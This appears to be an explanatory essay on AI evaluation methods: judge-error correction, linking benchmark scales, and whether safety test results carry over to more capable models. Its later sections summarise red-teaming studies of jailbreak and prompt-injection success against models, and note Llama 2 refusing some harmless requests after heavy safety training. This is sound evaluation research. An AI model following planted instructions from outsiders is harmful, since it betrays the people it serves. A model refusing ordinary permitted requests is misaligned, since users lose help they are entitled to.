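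The evaluator chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. When there are very many unlabelled answers, the best value is Jθ(1 − θ) / [*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the share of answers that the judge accepts. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone. A poor judge therefore makes PPI++ less useful but doesn't make its estimates unstable, unlike those of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which divides by J.

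Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even basic prediction-powered inference, with λ fixed at 1, has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. Their result assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being scored, so it doesn't cover labelled answers from an older model.

Fiedler showed that if an evaluator uses PPI++ with another model's labels, λ has to equal 1/J for the estimate to be unbiased, even when the judge's error rates are the same for both models. With that value, the estimate is identical to the Rogan–Gladen one. The benefits of PPI++ therefore come from having labels for the model under test.

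Calibrating each model separately requires new labels for every model. At 200 labels per model, evaluating 20 models takes 4,000 labels, compared with 200 for shared calibration. Fiedler also tested whether a fixed number of labels is better used on one model or divided between two. The PPI++ results in the table use half as many labelled questions per model, so the total is the same as for shared calibration. PPI++ was still closer to the truth in seven of the eight comparisons.

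However, its intervals were wide. In mathematics, they extended about 7 points on either side of the estimate, or about 4 with twice as many labels. Both are too wide to distinguish two models whose accuracies differ by a point or two.

In biology, PPI++ ranked the models correctly but made Gemma's lead about three times too large, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value. Fiedler links these errors to the judges' poor quality. Chance may be a better explanation, since PPI++ relies mostly on the labels when J is low. When Mistral Large judges Gemma 3, the formula implies that the verdicts reduce the estimate's variance by less than 1%. The third of the questions used for calibration may have been easier for Gemma, and harder for Qwen, than the rest. Both judges' results come from the same random split, so they don't independently confirm each other.

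How much a judge can help also depends on how good it is compared with the model it grades. With unlimited unlabelled answers, PPI++ reduces the number of labels needed by a share

J²θ(1 − θ) / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

When Mistral Large grades Qwen on mathematics, it reduces the labels needed by about 35%. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity both equal the accuracy of the model it grades, the reduction is 14% at 70% accuracy and 39% at 90%, and it never reaches half. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a general version of this limit in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024): if the judge is no more accurate than the evaluated model, no method of correcting its verdicts can save more than half of the labels. The saving is therefore most limited for models stronger than any available judge.

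### Using a few labels to test an old correction

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose a compromise between reusing a judge's error rates and estimating them again for each model. The evaluator learns how the judge's scores relate to trusted labels on one base system, then collects a few trusted labels for each new system. If the corrected scores for the new system are too high or too low on average, the evaluator recalibrates or declines to report an absolute score.

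The test used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five systems. The correction learned on the base system passed the check for a copy of that system, for a "premium" system and for one with a different prompt. It failed for a system designed to be unhelpful, whose trusted labels averaged 0.31 below the corrected scores. With trusted labels for 5% of the answers, the method ordered 99% of pairs of systems correctly.

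These results are encouraging, but the test was easy in some respects. Four of the ten pairs of systems include the deliberately unhelpful one. The trusted labels came from GPT-5 rather than people, so a pass means the corrected scores matched GPT-5's on average. The test would miss any mistake that GPT-5 shares with the judge.

A check with few labels can also detect only large failures. If the errors of individual corrected scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, reliably detecting an average shift of 0.31 takes about four labels, while detecting a shift of 0.02 takes nearly 800. A shift of 0.02 can still matter, because two competing models may differ by only that much.

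Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, compared two uses for a few labels from a new task: testing whether an old correction still works and fitting a new one. They studied confidence calibration, the more common meaning of "calibration", and moved corrections between types of task instead of between models. In 448 transfers among eight tasks, corrections learned on another task worsened the judge's confidence scores in 34% of cases with Platt scaling, a standard method, and in 13% with temperature scaling, a simpler one. When they used 16 labels from the new task to fit a new correction, those figures fell to 12% and 9%. When they used the same 16 labels to formally test whether the old correction had failed, the test never rejected a correction. Even with 1,024 labels, it detected only 13% of harmful transfers in a simulation.

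Another approach is to learn a correction that adapts to the answers. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) does this for judges that choose between two answers and state how confident they are. The method, CallM, uses a numerical representation of how the two answers differ to adjust the judge's confidence where it is systematically too high or too low on labelled examples. In principle, this can correct a bias towards long answers and a bias towards the judge's own model family at the same time, even if the evaluator hasn't identified either.

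On five sets of preference data, with Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B as the judge, CallM reduced the error related to answer position by a median of 64%, to length by 60% and to model family by 46%. The judge also agreed with the preference labels about 4.6 percentage points more often on average. Telling CallM about these three factors reduced the errors further.

If differences in sensitivity between models come from features such as length or style, a correction like this could work better on new models than one fixed pair of error rates. The experiments don't show whether it does, because they separated the training and test prompts but not the models, so CallM could learn from other answers by the same models it was tested on. The paper also warns that the method may not protect groups absent from the labelled data. A new model much more capable than any labelled one could easily be such a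 group.

### Do judges make more mistakes on stronger models?

A judge's error rates probably change with the capability of the model it grades. A stronger model's remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot than a weaker model's, which would lower specificity. Some of its right answers may also be too difficult for the judge to follow, which would lower sensitivity.

The bias formula shows how much each change would matter. The table assumes that the evaluator measured a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 on the reference model.

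| Evaluated model | Change in the judge's error rates | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, 95% correct | Specificity falls to 0.5 | 97% |
| Strong, 95% correct | Sensitivity falls to 0.8 | 81% |
| Weak, 30% correct | Specificity rises to 0.95 | 15% |

For a strong model, a large fall in specificity has little effect on estimated accuracy, because the model makes few mistakes. It matters more if those mistakes are the focus, since the estimated error rate falls from 5% to about 3%. A much smaller fall in sensitivity lowers the model's estimated accuracy by 14 points. At least for estimates of accuracy, failing to recognise right answers is therefore the greater risk when a judge grades models above its own level. For weak models, specificity matters most.

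None of the experiments in this section measured how a judge's error rates change over a wide range of capability. Fiedler chose Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B because they were about equally accurate. The judges' error rates still differed enough between the two models to reverse the models' order in biology, so reusing error rates can fail even without a capability gap. Both judges, including the one from Gemma's own family, also had a lower J on Gemma 3 in all four subjects.

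The closest thing to evidence for reusing error rates on a more capable model is the "premium" system that passed Landesberg and Narayan's check, but it is a single system labelled by GPT-5. Afrin and Shihab studied differences in accuracy between tasks rather than models. Platt scaling tended to do more harm when the difference between two tasks was larger, but the correlation was only 0.25 and its confidence interval included zero. When a different small model wrote the answers, the correlation fell to 0.09. They also proved that two cases with the same difference in accuracy can have completely different outcomes. If the same is true between models, evaluators can't use the size of the capability gap alone to decide whether to reuse error rates.

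A direct test would have people label answers to the same questions from models of very different capability, then compare the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each model. For a strong model, a small random sample would contain too few wrong answers to measure specificity precisely. Among 200 answers from a model that is right 95% of the time, only about ten are wrong, so a specificity near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The evaluator would have to search for wrong answers or label thousands of answers. Evaluators who grade harmful behaviour have the same difficulty when the harmful answers they need to detect are rare.

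## How many fixed points does a capability scale need?

Correcting a judge's errors makes the scores on one benchmark more accurate, but it doesn't help an evaluator compare two models that took different benchmarks. Evaluators often face this problem because they stop using a benchmark once strong models score near 100% on it. To compare old models with new ones, they need some models that took both benchmarks, so they can convert scores from one to the other. Psychometricians, who study educational and psychological tests, call this conversion linking, or equating if the two tests are meant to be interchangeable.

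Suppose a model scores 60 on an old test and 40 on a new one. If this is the only model that took both, the simplest rule is to add 20 to every new score. Then a second model scores 90 on the old test and 80 on the new one. Between the two models, 40 points on the new test correspond to 30 points on the old one, so a straight line through both has a slope of 0.75:

old score = 60 + 0.75 × (new score − 40).

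If this line is right, adding 20 is correct only for a new score of 40. It turns a new score of 80 into 100 instead of 90, and a new score of 10 into 30 instead of 37.5.

### What each kind of equating assumes

Adding a constant is called mean equating. The constant is the difference between the shared test-takers' average scores. This method assumes that a point is worth the same on both tests, and using a second model doesn't correct that assumption. In the example, the averages are 75 and 60, so mean equating with both models adds 15 and converts a new score of 10 to 25, which is further from the line than before.

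Linear equating matches the standard deviations of the scores as well as the averages, which gives the slope of 0.75. It assumes that the two score distributions differ only in centre and spread. Equipercentile equating avoids this assumption by treating two scores as equivalent if the same share of test-takers falls below each. It can therefore fit a curved relationship between the tests, but it needs many test-takers at every level. A school exam may have thousands of test-takers, while two AI benchmarks may have only a dozen models in common. All three methods assume that the tests measure the same ability and that a rule learned from the shared test-takers applies to everyone else.

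The straight line in the example can't be right everywhere, because it converts a perfect score on the new test to 105 on the old one. Using log-odds avoids this problem. The first model's odds of a right answer are 1.5 on the old test (60 to 40) and 0.67 on the new one, and the second model's are 9 and 4. Both pairs have a ratio of 2.25, so multiplying the odds on the new test by 2.25 gives both models' odds on the old test. The first model alone would have been enough to find that number.

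| New score | Add 20 | Straight line | Multiply the odds by 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 37.5 | 20 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 | 80 | 75 | 77 |
| 80 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 | 120 | 105 | 100 |

The last two rules nearly agree for scores between those of the shared models, but they differ by 17.5 points at a new score of 10. An evaluator would need a third, weaker model to choose between them. The number of fixed points needed therefore depends on what the evaluator assumes about how the scales are related. One is enough if the scales differ only by a shift, but two are needed if the relationship is a line, and more if it is an unknown curve.

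The distance between the fixed points matters too. Suppose each shared model's old score has a standard error of 2 points. If the shared models scored 40 and 80 on the new test, the straight line converts a new score of 80 with a standard error of 2 points. If they scored 40 and 50 instead, the standard error at 80 would be 10 points, as large as the error from adding 20.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

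The research organisation Epoch AI links dozens of benchmarks in this way to produce its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method. They give each model *m* a capability *C*ₘ, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*_b and a slope α_b, and set

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b)),

where σ is the curve that the Bradley–Terry model uses to turn a gap in strength into a win probability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. This is close to item response theory (IRT), except that it uses a model's overall score on each benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three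 benchmarks or fewer.

The scores can't determine all of these numbers. As with Bradley–Terry strengths, only differences matter, so we can add the same amount to every capability and every difficulty without changing any predicted score. If we divide every capability and difficulty by a positive number *k* and multiply every slope by *k*, the predicted scores don't change either:

*k*α_b(*C*ₘ/*k* − *D*_b/*k*) = α_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b).

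The scale needs two constraints because its origin and unit are both arbitrary. Ho and colleagues took both constraints from a single benchmark, setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI's public index instead fixes two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If Epoch AI had fixed only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 could be at 131 or 1,300 and the predicted benchmark scores would be the same.

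### References that only name the units

Choosing these two points adds no error to comparisons between models, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't make a thermometer less accurate. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65 (the last two at their high reasoning settings). That puts o1-mini 53% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5, whatever the origin and unit. When the researchers used other benchmarks in place of WinoGrande, the estimates changed very little. In theory, they shouldn't change at all once converted to the same units. The small differences may come from a penalty in the fitting method that pulls all estimates towards zero, which makes them depend slightly on where zero is.

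The choice does affect how the index displays uncertainty. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty because their values are fixed, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Revising the estimate for either model would therefore move all the others. In the paper's units, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and o1 is at 2.28, which would put o1 at about 141 on the public scale. If new results raised GPT-5 from 2.65 to 2.75 and left the estimates for the other two unchanged, o1 would drop to 140.

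Two fixed points also don't give a score a practical meaning. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says absolute values are meaningless by themselves and that the choice of the two models may be revisited. Ho and colleagues suggest reading differences in terms of familiar models, such as "half the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5", or converting capabilities into the length of tasks a model can complete. With their conversion, a difference of 0.1 in capability changes the estimated task length by about 45%, so small errors look much larger.

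### References that link weak and strong models

A benchmark or model can introduce errors if the estimated distance between weak and strong models depends on its data. GPT-2 would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and o3 would probably score close to 100% on WinoGrande, so neither benchmark can measure the distance between these two models. The estimate has to come from a chain of models and benchmarks in between, and an error in one link affects every comparison that depends on it.

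Ho and colleagues estimate that the most capable models improve by 0.55 units a year. To test how much this depends on the choice of data, they left out random benchmarks 100 times, and 95% of the resulting estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. When they added the sparse results from before 2023, the estimate was 0.42. A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* had asked for this kind of extension, to show that the method can adapt when today's benchmarks saturate. The result is only partly reassuring, because the overall trend remained but its estimated rate fell by almost a quarter.

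The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is especially hard to estimate. Most models score near zero on them, where the curve is flat, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates these benchmarks' difficulty as a result. Scores on the flat part of the curve carry little information, which is also why a much stronger model is a poor reference.

### An audit of ten linking benchmarks

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a scale from 4,605 scores of 782 models on 64 benchmarks to measure how fast the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen. Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones. Zhu required each to have at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024, with the later models' scores reasonably spread out. Zhu estimated the difficulty and slope of these ten first, then held them fixed while fitting everything else. This stops new benchmarks with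 few results from distorting the scale, but any fault in the ten linking benchmarks carries over to all the others.

The audit checked whether a benchmark is equally hard for models with the same estimated capability, regardless of when they were released. If newer models do better than their estimated capability predicts, for example, the questions may have leaked into their training data. One test compared models released before the benchmark with those released after it, and another compared models by year of release. Both allowed for scores bunching up near 100%.

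| Linking benchmark | Models before July 2024 | Later models | Before and after the benchmark's release | By year of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 38 | 217 | Too few models | Flagged |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 21 | 209 | Flagged | Not flagged |
| WeirdML | 10 | 150 | Flagged | Not flagged |
| MMLU | 102 | 33 | Too few models | Flagged |
| MATH Level 5 | 34 | 74 | Too few models | Not flagged |
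| WinoGrande | 69 | 11 | Too few models | Flagged |
| ARC Challenge | 66 | 10 | Too few models | Flagged |
| METR time horizons | 11 | 38 | Flagged | Too few models |
| HellaSwag | 60 | 10 | Too few models | Flagged |
| GSM8K | 69 | 16 | Too few models | Flagged |

Zhu planned to compare models released before and after each benchmark as the main test, but seven of the ten benchmarks are older than nearly all the models. The test by year flagged six benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, which also sets the scale's origin and unit. Zhu then refitted the scale without those six. The original and refitted scales ranked 496 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.998.

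But the distances between models changed enough to alter the main result. With all ten linking benchmarks, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 59% a year, and without the six it fell by about 32%. These figures treat the capability estimates as exact. A model one standard deviation more capable typically cost 2.7 times as much on the full scale and 1.6 times as much on the reduced one. New models were about 1.5 standard deviations more capable on either scale, but that improvement corresponds to a smaller price increase on the reduced scale. Zhu concludes that agreement on rankings doesn't justify claims about levels or increments.

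The size of the effect is uncertain. Zhu's planned method, which allows for error in the capability estimates, gives a fall of 40% a year with all ten benchmarks and 29% without the six. The interval for the difference includes zero. Zhu also notes that models from different years differ in ways other than their exposure to leaked questions, so the flags don't prove contamination.

Removing the six benchmarks also removes most of the evidence about older models. Of the 480 pairings between the ten linking benchmarks and models from before July 2024, 404 involve those six. Some of the change could therefore come from having fewer pairings to link the models, rather than from any fault in the six. The reduced scale may not be cleaner, since it still includes three benchmarks that failed the main test. Only MATH Level 5 passed every test that had enough models.

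### A scale with few tasks at the top

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems' ability to work autonomously, measures models on a scale of human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The unit doesn't depend on a reference model, but the estimate is reliable only if there are enough tasks near the model's limit.

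Long tasks are scarce. The task set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer. METR measured how long people took on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The previous version had 14 tasks that long out of 170, and the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4.4 times the estimate. The additional tasks reduced this to 2.3 times, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the new set as nearly saturated.

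With so few tasks at the top, the result depends heavily on the fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the fitting method reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The mistake involved regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme.

A simplified example shows why strong models are more sensitive to this kind of change. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. Its success rate would fall to 50% at about 20 hours. If the log-odds fall by 0.7 instead, that point is about 16 hours, or 20% lower. For a model that already fails half the four-hour tasks, the same change in slope makes no difference, because its 50% point is measured directly at four hours.

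Critics have found similar gaps lower on the scale. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, a range that contains only 14 of METR's tasks. Another post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is clearly more capable than GPT-4, yet their confidence intervals overlap substantially. METR's tasks could still separate the two despite this overlap, because models that attempt the same tasks share some of the uncertainty.

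In a note published by METR (2026), a staff member who is one of the method's main authors defends the core results but also warns that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

The scarcity isn't always at the top of the scale. On Zhu's scale, the most capable models have the smallest standard errors because developers and leaderboards test them on more benchmarks. But Zhu's statistical model assumes that a score is equally informative at every level of capability, so these standard errors don't account for the information lost when scores approach 100%.

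### Can one number rank models with different strengths?

Suppose model A is better at coding and model B is better at interpreting images. Their order on a single scale depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the evaluator includes. Adding more fixed points doesn't solve this, because a single scale can't show that each model is better at a different task.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report examples from their own data. Their index predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

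Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that any score depends on a theory of what capability is, which evaluators usually leave unstated. An average treats every question as equally informative, but in IRT, two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they fail on different questions. IRT also allows a model to have several abilities, each of which matters more for some questions than for others. A scale with *K* abilities needs *K* + 1 fixed points. With two abilities, for example, an evaluator can stretch, tilt or rotate the axes without changing any prediction, so fixing the scale takes three reference models that don't lie on one line.

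Ho and colleagues found that their single-number capability index explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with results for more than 40 models. That supports using the index for long-term trends. It is weaker support for using the index to compare two leading models, since a small lead can easily reflect the choice of benchmarks.

Results on individual questions are less favourable. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, ranked six models by their overall performance on each benchmark and had them answer every question 20 times. They flagged questions on which success didn't rise with the models' rank, using a test that should wrongly flag at most about 5%. On GPQA, which contains difficult science questions, they flagged 48% to 58%, depending on which six models they used. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, they flagged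 4% when all the models were from the Qwen2.5 family and 28% when they were from several families.

The GSM8K result suggests that one scale works better within a family than across families. The GPQA result is harder to interpret because the Qwen models had at most 32 billion parameters, and a model that knows a little may choose a tempting wrong answer more often than one that guesses. Hu and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to review a question, not proof that it is faulty.

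Evaluators can also report several scores. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a version of the index with a separate capability score for each subject area. This version keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, so the subject scores share a common scale. But the general index estimates those values by assuming that each AI system has only one capability. If most of the models tested on a coding benchmark happened to be unusually good at coding, the general index would underestimate the benchmark's difficulty, and that error would carry over into the coding scores.

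Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, define the scale with written descriptions instead of other models. The descriptions cover increasing levels of difficulty on 18 dimensions, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of different fields, with three example tasks for each level. A language model uses them to rate every question, and a model's ability on each dimension depends on the levels at which it succeeds. In one of their examples, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second dimension is too low.

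A model's profile on these scales doesn't change when other models are added or removed, and the difficulty ratings predicted success on new benchmarks better than the methods Zhou and colleagues compared them with. They describe the scales as ones that don't saturate, but the highest level in the first version, "5+", covers everything from level 5 upwards. Distinguishing between tasks in that range would require new descriptions and a language model able to apply them correctly.

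## Do safety results obtained on one model hold for a more capable one?

Placing a new model slightly too high or too low on an index does little harm by itself, but a similar error in safety testing could lead a developer to release a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one. Evaluators still use fixed references in safety work because full testing is slow and expensive. They test every model against the same attacker, compare a new model with an older one whose risks they have accepted, rely on a single trial with human participants, or ask every model the same questions.

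### An attacker of fixed strength

In red-teaming, people or language models attack a model to test whether it will give harmful help or follow instructions it should ignore. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that work. When the same attacker tests every model, that attacker is the reference. A low success rate could then mean that the target has good safeguards, or only that the attacker is weak compared with the target.

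Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how much this capability gap matters, using more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The attackers were 22 open-weight models. The researchers had removed their safety training so that none would refuse to take part. The 29 targets also included closed models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and a separate judge decided whether any attempt had worked. The researchers used scores on MMLU-Pro to measure capability and defined the gap in log-odds units:

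δ = ln[*a* / (1 − *a*)] − ln[*t* / (1 − *t*)],

where *a* is the attacker's score and *t* the target's. For each target, they then fitted the success rate *s* with

ln[*s* / (1 − *s*)] = *k*δ + *b*.

The slope *k* determines how quickly success changes with the gap, and *b* determines how often an attacker succeeds when it is level with the target.

Average attack success rose almost in a straight line with the attacker's MMLU-Pro score, and it fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker. The curve for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models closely matched the results for closed models from Google and OpenAI, all of which scored higher than every attacker. Success rates did not exceed 20% when the capability gap was below −3.5, which is about the gap between an attacker that scores 15% and a target that scores 85%.

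A developer could therefore see attack success fall from one model to the next without having improved the safeguards. Suppose an attacker succeeds on 40% of requests against a model that scores 62% on MMLU-Pro, and the next model scores 82%. The capability gap between attacker and target widens by about one unit. With a slope of 1.5, near the middle of the fitted values, success falls to 13%. The flattest and steepest fitted slopes give 21% and 6%. These lower rates assume that the attacker has not improved, and one that had improved as much as the target would still succeed on 40%.

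This calculation assumes that both targets lie on the same curve, but models often don't. Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B have similar MMLU-Pro scores (about 26% and 27%), yet according to their fitted curves, an equally capable attacker succeeds on about 2% of requests against Llama and 44% against Vicuna. Llama's curve fits poorly, but Panfilov and colleagues found that four early Llama models were all much harder to attack than their capability predicted. They attribute this to unusually heavy safety training, which made Llama 2 refuse even some harmless requests.

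The fit is also weak for the most capable targets. The fitted curve explains 82% of the variation in success rates against Qwen2.5 32B, but only 31% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 29% against o3. Every attacker was less capable than these closed models, so the experiment doesn't show what an attacker at o3's level would achieve.

The researchers extended the curve to predict that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. They assumed that a human expert would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, so they used a test of academic knowledge as a measure of skill at attacking. They acknowledge that special training could make a model a much stronger attacker than expected from its score.

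OpenAI has since trained such an attacker, GPT-Red. In the paper *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested it on prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. On scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than either human red-teamers or GPT-5.5. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its newer models to resist attack, so if it rarely succeeds against them, that may be partly because they have learned to resist this particular attacker.

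*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) kept the targets fixed and varied the attacker's capability. Every target became less resistant as the attacker became more capable, including models that had seemed robust on public tests. Fewer than 1% of attacks reused from a human competition had succeeded against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The planted instructions were random and mostly harmless, so the experiment measures whether a model follows an outsider's instructions, not whether it would do serious damage. For Gemini, the researchers also switched off protections outside the model.

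A low success rate shows that a model withstands attackers as strong as the one tested who make a similar number of attempts. That may be what an evaluator needs to know if the likely attackers are ordinary users. Automated attackers are also cheap, and Panfilov and colleagues spent only about $2,000 on access to closed models. If the same attacker succeeds more often against a more capable model, the evaluator has a clear warning, because the wider capability gap should have made the attack harder.

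### How much does a failed attack prove?

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for the evidence in a clean result. Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security company. Let *q*₁ be the chance that an attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. After *n* independent campaigns that all fail, the evaluator should multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by

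[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

The first two rows of the table use Kaur's illustrative rates, and the third adds a weak attacker.

| Attacker | Success against an unsafe model | Success against a safe model | Multiply the odds of "unsafe" after one failure by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the two well | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| Beats almost everything | 90% | 85% | 0.67 |
| Beats almost nothing | 2% | 1% | 0.99 |

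It would take about 216 independent failures by the weak attacker to provide as much evidence as one failure by the first attacker. A fixed attacker may keep failing for the same reason, in which case repeating the test adds little evidence. As with reference models on a leaderboard, an attacker that is much too strong or much too weak reveals little about the differences between models.

The formula requires *q*₁ and *q*₀, but an attacker's published success rates don't include them. To measure them, evaluators would have to try the attacker on models of similar capability that they already know to be safe or unsafe. No such models exist for a model more capable than any before it, so evaluators would have to estimate both rates from weaker models.

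*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova et al., 2026) examines when attack success rates can support a claim that one system is safer than another. It treats each rate as an estimate of a quantity defined by a distribution of attacks and a definition of success. If two evaluations differ in either, their rates estimate different quantities. Using the same attacker for every model helps, provided its attacks still represent those the newer model will face. The comparison can also be wrong if the judge's error rates differ between models.

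### A model already accepted as safe

EU rules let a provider use an earlier model as a reference. Providers can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission says the Code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The chairs who drafted the chapter assumed there would be 5 to 15 such providers, according to their statement on the website *AI Act Documents*.

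The chapter normally requires independent external evaluators to test a model. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to another model that already complies with the Code, or that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that providers don't have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". METR's (2025) example framework for companies that follow the Code includes a section on such models in its risk assessment.

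According to the encyclopedia article, "similarly safe" depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. A model that clearly outscores its reference should therefore not qualify, so the exemption doesn't generally allow an old safety result to be applied to a more capable model. It makes most sense for small updates and cheaper variants, where repeating every external test would take time, money and scarce evaluators while probably revealing little.

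Even so, a test that finds no difference doesn't prove that two models are comparable. Suppose each model answers 200 questions about a dangerous subject and the reference gets 90% right. The standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the evaluator would miss a real four-point increase more than half the time. Showing that the new model is at most 2 points better takes about 2,800 questions per model, if both really score 90% and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of success. (Fewer are enough if the models tend to miss the same questions.)

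Small differences can also accumulate. If a developer allows a 2-point increase at each release and compares each model only with its immediate predecessor, the fifth successor could score 10 points above the original. Comparing every successor with the last fully evaluated model avoids this drift.

Developers also compare new models with old ones in system cards, the safety reports they publish with a release. According to Kaur, they usually score a model's answers to adversarial prompts and compare the results with those of earlier versions or with fixed thresholds. Wallace and colleagues make a similar comparison when they claim that GPT-5.6 is OpenAI's most robust model yet against prompt injection. That ranking doesn't show that GPT-5.6 is robust enough for a particular use.

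An old safety result may fail for a more capable model because the old model was safe partly through incompetence. Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which more capable models refused harmful requests more consistently, while weaker ones often failed to produce anything harmful because they weren't useful enough. The probability of real help with a harmful request is

P(complies) × P(help is good enough, if it complies).

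If the old model complies with 20% of harmful requests and 5% of those answers are good enough to be useful, it gives useful help on 1% of requests. If its successor complies with only 10% but 60% of those answers are good enough, it gives useful help on 6%. The successor is six times as dangerous by this measure, but an evaluator who compared only refusal rates would conclude that it was safer.

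A reduction in harm is also harder to confirm when the harm is rare. According to Kaur, safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. Suppose the earlier model gave harmful answers to 1% of prompts, and its successor gives none in 520, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench. This result is about 14 times as likely if the rate has halved as if it hasn't changed. If the earlier rate was 0.1%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely. An evaluator would then need about 4,600 prompts with no harmful answers for strong evidence, meaning a result ten times as likely under the lower rate. These figures again assume that the prompts are independent and represent real use, which is doubtful if the new model can do harmful things its predecessor couldn't.

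The practical case for inferring a new model's safety from an earlier model's is strongest when the earlier model has been widely used, because evaluators then have evidence from outside the laboratory. But there seems to be no public record of how often such inferences are wrong. To find out, evaluators would have to run full evaluations on models that developers had accepted by comparison with an earlier one, and count how many fail.

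### One trial with human participants

Benchmarks can show that a model knows a lot about biology, but not whether it helps a beginner do dangerous laboratory work. To test this, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Between June and August 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The language models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including the Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 generation, and ran without safety classifiers.

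The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 participants with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with language models reducing the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

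The other results were somewhat more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with language models also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After the trial, the researchers combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models would raise success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

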